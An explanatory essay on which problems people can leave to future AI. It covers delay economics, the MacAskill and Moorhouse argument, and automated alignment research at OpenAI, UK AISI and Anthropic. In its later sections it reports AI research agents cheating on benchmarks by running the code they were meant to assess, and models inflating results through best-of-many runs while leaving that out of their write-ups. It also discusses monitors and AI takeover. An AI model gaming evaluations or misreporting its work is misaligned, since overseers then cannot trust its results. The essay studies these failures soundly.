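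A region can also hedge by buying some equipment now and waiting for a better tool to do the rest. If it protects hospitals and water pumps first, the first few purchases might prevent most of the damage. If every piece of equipment did the same amount of good, buying half now would only give the average of the results from buying everything now and from waiting. Similarly, the best plan in Neil Grant's climate model made large emissions cuts at the start in case carbon removal failed.

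### Who estimates the odds?

The rule depends on the estimate of p, and the person who makes the estimate may gain from delay. Suppose a minister decides for the region but counts only a quarter of the delay damage, because most of it falls on other people. For the minister, D is $7.5 million and D′ is $20 million, so the minister prefers to wait whenever p is above 22%. The region's threshold is still 62%. If the minister privately thinks p is 40%, waiting benefits the minister at the region's expense, and the minister can justify it only by claiming that p is above 62%. A minister who expects to leave office before any of the later bills arrive would prefer to wait whatever the value of p.

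The minister can do this without lying, by asking the most hopeful engineers or by using the chance that someone will invent the tool instead of the chance that it will be deployed in time. Companies that sell existing equipment have the opposite incentive, so their estimates may be too low.

The region also has to act if the tool fails to arrive, and by then someone else may be in charge. A reader of Centauri Dreams argues that leaving a voyage to people not yet born amounts to doing nothing, since they will make their own decision. The next minister may find it just as convenient to wait another ten years. Repeated delays are also evidence about the forecasts. If a tool really had a 70% chance of meeting each deadline, independently of the others, it would miss three in a row less than 3% of the time, so after three misses the region should doubt the 70% estimate.

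It could also ask the tool's supplier to cover the $80 million loss if the tool doesn't arrive. A supplier who thinks success is 90% likely should expect that guarantee to cost $8 million on average. If the supplier charges $40 million for it, either the supplier's real estimate is much lower or the supplier can't afford the risk.

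## Which problems cannot be left to later AI?

The rule for waiting depends on the chance that a tool will be in use by the time people need it. For some problems, that chance is close to zero however capable AI becomes, because the damage, or the last opportunity to prevent it, comes before the AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse try to identify these problems, starting with an argument that people need to work on only one problem.

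### The case for working only on AI safety

The argument has four steps:

1. Many of the problems that advanced AI will bring, such as new weapons and disputes over who owns resources in space, will arise only once it exists.
2. If that AI is unsafe, it will take control, and nobody's preparations for the other problems will matter.
3. If it is safe, people can ask it to solve the other problems.
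4. So the only thing worth working on now is how to make advanced AI safe.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say the view that problems can be left to later AI is common among people who expect AI to become far smarter than humans. They accept part of it. If AI soon speeds up drug discovery, a chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. But they describe several conditions under which leaving a problem to AI is a mistake.

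### Problems that arrive first

AI won't gain every ability at once. It might be able to flood a country with persuasive falsehoods before it can help a government deal with them.

A more serious example is that a political leader or the head of an AI company might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. Later, more capable AI might know how to restore the balance of power, but whoever had seized power would control that AI too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before that of AI taking over by itself, because a takeover is easier with help from people who already have some power.

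Sometimes people can delay a problem until better help is available. For example, countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems without wide approval. People could then use advanced AI to work out how to govern space settlement before anyone had begun it, but countries would have to make the agreement before they had that help.

### Opportunities that close early

It may be best to act early even on problems that will arise late, because early decisions set precedents. Countries are now working out rules for autonomous weapons, and these could affect how many armed drones they build later. The main space treaty has changed little in nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new space agreements by around 2027, and these might still apply when companies can mine asteroids.

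Some preparations also take years. Politicians and company heads typically serve for several years, so some of the people who will make decisions about advanced AI may already be in their jobs when it arrives. They need time to learn, because a minister who has never thought about advanced AI may not be able to use even excellent advice during a crisis.

Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Almost everyone in the United States might now support rules that stop any small group from taking over the government. Once it is clear which group could do so, its members will have a reason to oppose those rules and more power to block them.

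### Changing the help that AI gives

People can also act now to change when AI help arrives, what it is like and who gets it.

Collecting good data on a problem could let developers train an AI to work on it sooner. Governments could also remove rules that stop officials from using AI. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper in 2025, American and British civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. MacAskill and Moorhouse think gaining even a few months could be very valuable when technology is changing quickly.

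Depending on its character, an AI adviser might flatter a politician and help with any selfish plan, or it might challenge the politician's views and refuse to help with such plans. Developers already write specifications for how their models should behave, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want them to settle difficult cases in advance, such as what an AI should do if it has to obey both the president and the constitution, and the president gives an order that might be unconstitutional.

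Advanced AI might be available only to the leaders of a few companies or to one government, and everyone else would then find it hard to hold them to account. Wider access would help, though developers would still have to withhold some knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons.

### What can wait

Besides manual drug searches, MacAskill and Moorhouse would put off most preparation for nanotechnology and for technology that shapes people's preferences. They expect both to arrive late, when much better AI can help. They still want a few people to become experts, because these technologies could affect other problems.

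In the drug example, the harm from waiting depends on when the AI arrives. If chemists stop searching for drug candidates now and AI takes over in 2028, patients will lose very little, but if it takes over in 2050, they will go without more than twenty years of discoveries. So a company that isn't sure of the date has a good reason to keep some chemists searching.

### A battery material, a pandemic and a treaty

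Most needs include some work that can wait and some that can't.

For a new battery material, searching through thousands of compounds by hand can most easily wait, because AI already proposes more crystals than laboratories can make. Testing and construction are harder to speed up, as the delays to Great River Energy's iron-air battery suggest. Test sites, grid connections and experience with multi-day storage would be useful whatever material AI eventually finds. Careful records of experiments, including failed ones, would also be useful because AI could learn from them. If the material arrives five years late, power plants will burn more gas in the meantime, but people can still adopt it then.

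Protection against engineered pandemics has to start much earlier. Someone might use AI to help design a dangerous virus before AI can do much to help defenders, who have to protect billions of people. Suppose such a virus infects one person and the number of infections doubles every four days. After 100 days, or 25 doublings, there would be about 34 million infections. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took 342 days from genome to authorisation. If AI helped cut that to 100 days, tens of millions of people would still catch the virus before the first dose.

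Masks and air filters work against many airborne viruses, so governments can buy them without knowing which virus is coming. They can also build vaccine factories and set up monitoring in advance. They can leave designing the vaccine until later, and they have to if the virus is unknown.

A treaty is harder to postpone because the reasons for signing it may disappear. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree now that whichever develops advanced AI first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it.

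A simple model shows why timing matters. Suppose a country values a share s of future resources at √s, so that the first few percent matter most. A guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, and a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. A country with a chance p of winning prefers any guaranteed share above p², and its rival prefers any share above (1 − p)². The remainder, which they can bargain over, is

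1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader needs at least | Rival needs at least | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | Nothing |

The room for a deal shrinks as the winner becomes clearer. The model assumes both countries dislike risk. If a government valued every extra percent equally, there would be nothing to bargain over even at the start.

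Negotiations are also slow. Countries negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1980 to 1992, and it took effect only in 1997. AI could draft a treaty in seconds but might not make parliaments approve one much faster.

The hardest part would be making sure the winner kept its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit this but think AI might help. Two AI negotiators could study both countries' secrets, report only the final deal and forget the rest. Better monitoring could show whether each side was complying. Countries could therefore leave some inspection methods until later, but they should try to agree on the main terms while both still have something to gain.

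### What if advanced AI isn't safe?

One criticism of MacAskill and Moorhouse is that they assume advanced AI can be made safe. They ask when people can leave problems to "aligned superintelligence", meaning AI that is far smarter than people and does what people intend, but they don't show that anyone will know how to build it.

In their defence, they are answering people who think safe AI would solve everything, so they assume AI will be safe to show that it still wouldn't. They also list an AI takeover among the problems people should prepare for now.

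But the assumption makes waiting look better than it is. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI capable of solving a problem arrives in time, and a 75% chance that people can trust it if it does. The chance of getting usable help is then 60%. In the earlier example of a region that needed protection from windless weeks, waiting paid only if that chance was above 62%, so the doubt about trust would reverse the decision.

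The original argument also omits two cases. AI might not take over but still give subtly bad advice, or it might be safe without anyone being able to confirm it. In either case, people would still face all their other problems without the help they had counted on. Avoiding this depends largely on how well they can check AI's work.

### Leaving AI safety research to AI

AI companies want to use AI for safety research too. This is the hardest case, because people need the results of that research to know whether they can trust the AI doing it.

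OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out an early version of the plan. OpenAI said it had no way to control AI much smarter than people, and that its existing methods relied on human supervisors, who would be unable to keep up with such AI. It wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align more capable systems.

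To check the results, AI would help people evaluate other AI, and automated tools would search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the models. Researchers would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the tests caught them. OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power it had already secured, and hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years, by July 2027.

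In May 2024 both leaders of the project left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received the computing power it was promised. The plan was therefore never properly tested.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its AI agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. People still set the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, and still says that such a system could also do safety research. In 2023, the company had hoped to solve the main safety problems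 by July 2027.

Critics of the 2023 plan objected that it let OpenAI justify building more powerful AI as a way of making AI safe. The company now says it should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), its chief scientist, Pachocki, calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

### Can people check the work?

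Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute think the plan could fail even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a programme in which each generation of AI helps to estimate how likely the next one is to be safe. If the estimate is good enough, developers release the next generation and use it to work on the one after that. The danger is that an estimate could be convincing but badly wrong.

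Some research tasks have a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem. Bowkis and colleagues call the others "fuzzy". People can do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus, but their judgement is often wrong on others, including many in safety research. Nobody can safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so researchers test something easier, such as whether it lies in an experiment. They then have to judge how well the result predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

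Human scientists make bad judgements too. In the nineteenth century most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, for which they had no good evidence. But Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI's mistakes may be harder to catch:

- Developers train AI to win human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't expect. It might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model it is testing that this is a test.
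- Copies of a model have the same weaknesses, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.
- AI can produce more research than people have time to check carefully.
- Some of its arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

Shared mistakes also make it hard to combine evidence. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how the model works, and there is a 10% chance that a flaw in this theory makes them all wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%.

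In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. In AI safety, developers might release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

### Anthropic's experiments

The most practical reply comes from Anthropic, which has tried giving AI safety problems that a computer can score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which a weak model taught a stronger one. The weak model stood in for people and the strong one for AI that is smarter than they are. The score was

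score = (result − teacher's performance) / (best possible performance − teacher's performance)

If the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and the student could reach 80% with perfect training, a student that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude then spent another five days, sharing their findings, and scored 0.97 for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on programming (0.47), but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Some of the copies also cheated. One ran the code it was meant to assess and read off the right answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

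In a larger study, Anthropic had Claude train other models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. On average, Claude's methods took models 85% of the way to a perfect score on the deception tests, compared with 20% for methods that human safety researchers proposed. The comparison was unfair to the humans, who had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Across all ten problems, Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

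The methods also worked on tests Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, close to the 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is early evidence that a weaker AI can help align a stronger one. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

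Anthropic replies to Bowkis and colleagues that their worry doesn't apply to work like this, because a benchmark decides whether a fix works and human misjudgement can't let errors through. That is largely right for the fix itself, but someone still has to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing and whether a model that stops lying in tests will also be honest in use. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full paper, acknowledges that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The team also didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

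Anthropic also hopes that better ways to train strong models using weak ones will help people train AI on fuzzier work. Another approach is to break a hard question into smaller ones that people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues think both ideas are worth pursuing, but neither is ready. Splitting a question helps only if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and existing methods don't deal well with errors that several answers share.

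Anthropic argues that safety research needs AI's help to keep pace as AI begins to build its successors. If human researchers can't finish in time on their own, imperfect help may be better than none. But the same argument supports slowing AI development, which would give people longer to check the work.

### How well does AI do research unaided?

In two recent tests on whole research projects, AI could do most of the technical work but showed poor judgment about what to try and what the results meant.

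*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent human-invented training method in which an AI model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the method, to invent something as good. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15% after the researchers allowed for slower training and excluded gains from repeated runs. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

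Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and choosing the best. If luck varies scores with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will, on average, look about 1.5 points better than the method is. Both models noted privately that this would inflate their scores, but Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. This is a bad sign for safety research, because people would have to check every result.

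Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human method in training and still couldn't match it. So coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personalities of language models and one about detecting when new data differ from what a model has learned to handle. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers graded its work from 1 to 6, as they would for a leading conference, and gave it a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

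The AI reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the experts surveyed beforehand had underestimated its engineering, expecting it to get stuck on technical errors. But it gave up its most ambitious ideas within ten hours, usually after small and unconvincing tests. On the personality question, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It spent less than half of its AI budget on either project.

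The AI could also find many of the flaws in its own work. A separate copy that reviewed the drafts never recommended accepting one, and many of its criticisms matched those of the human experts. The AI responded mostly by adding caveats instead of starting again. Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the AI often abandoned attractive claims when the evidence didn't support them.

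Two projects are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approaches. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same problems. More recent models haven't clearly overcome these problems. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

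AI companies report more impressive results from their own laboratories. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model from fairly vague instructions. Anthropic says that people now make less than 10% of the decisions about its research direction. These reports don't necessarily conflict with the independent tests, because improving a model is much easier to automate when a score shows whether each change helped.

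People can therefore already give AI the parts of safety research that have reliable scores. They can't leave it to judge whether a powerful new system is safe until they have better ways to check such judgements. Bowkis and colleagues suggest several experiments that could start now. In one, an AI hides errors in research papers, and people try to find them with another AI's help. The errors people miss would show which kinds of research done by AI they shouldn't yet trust.
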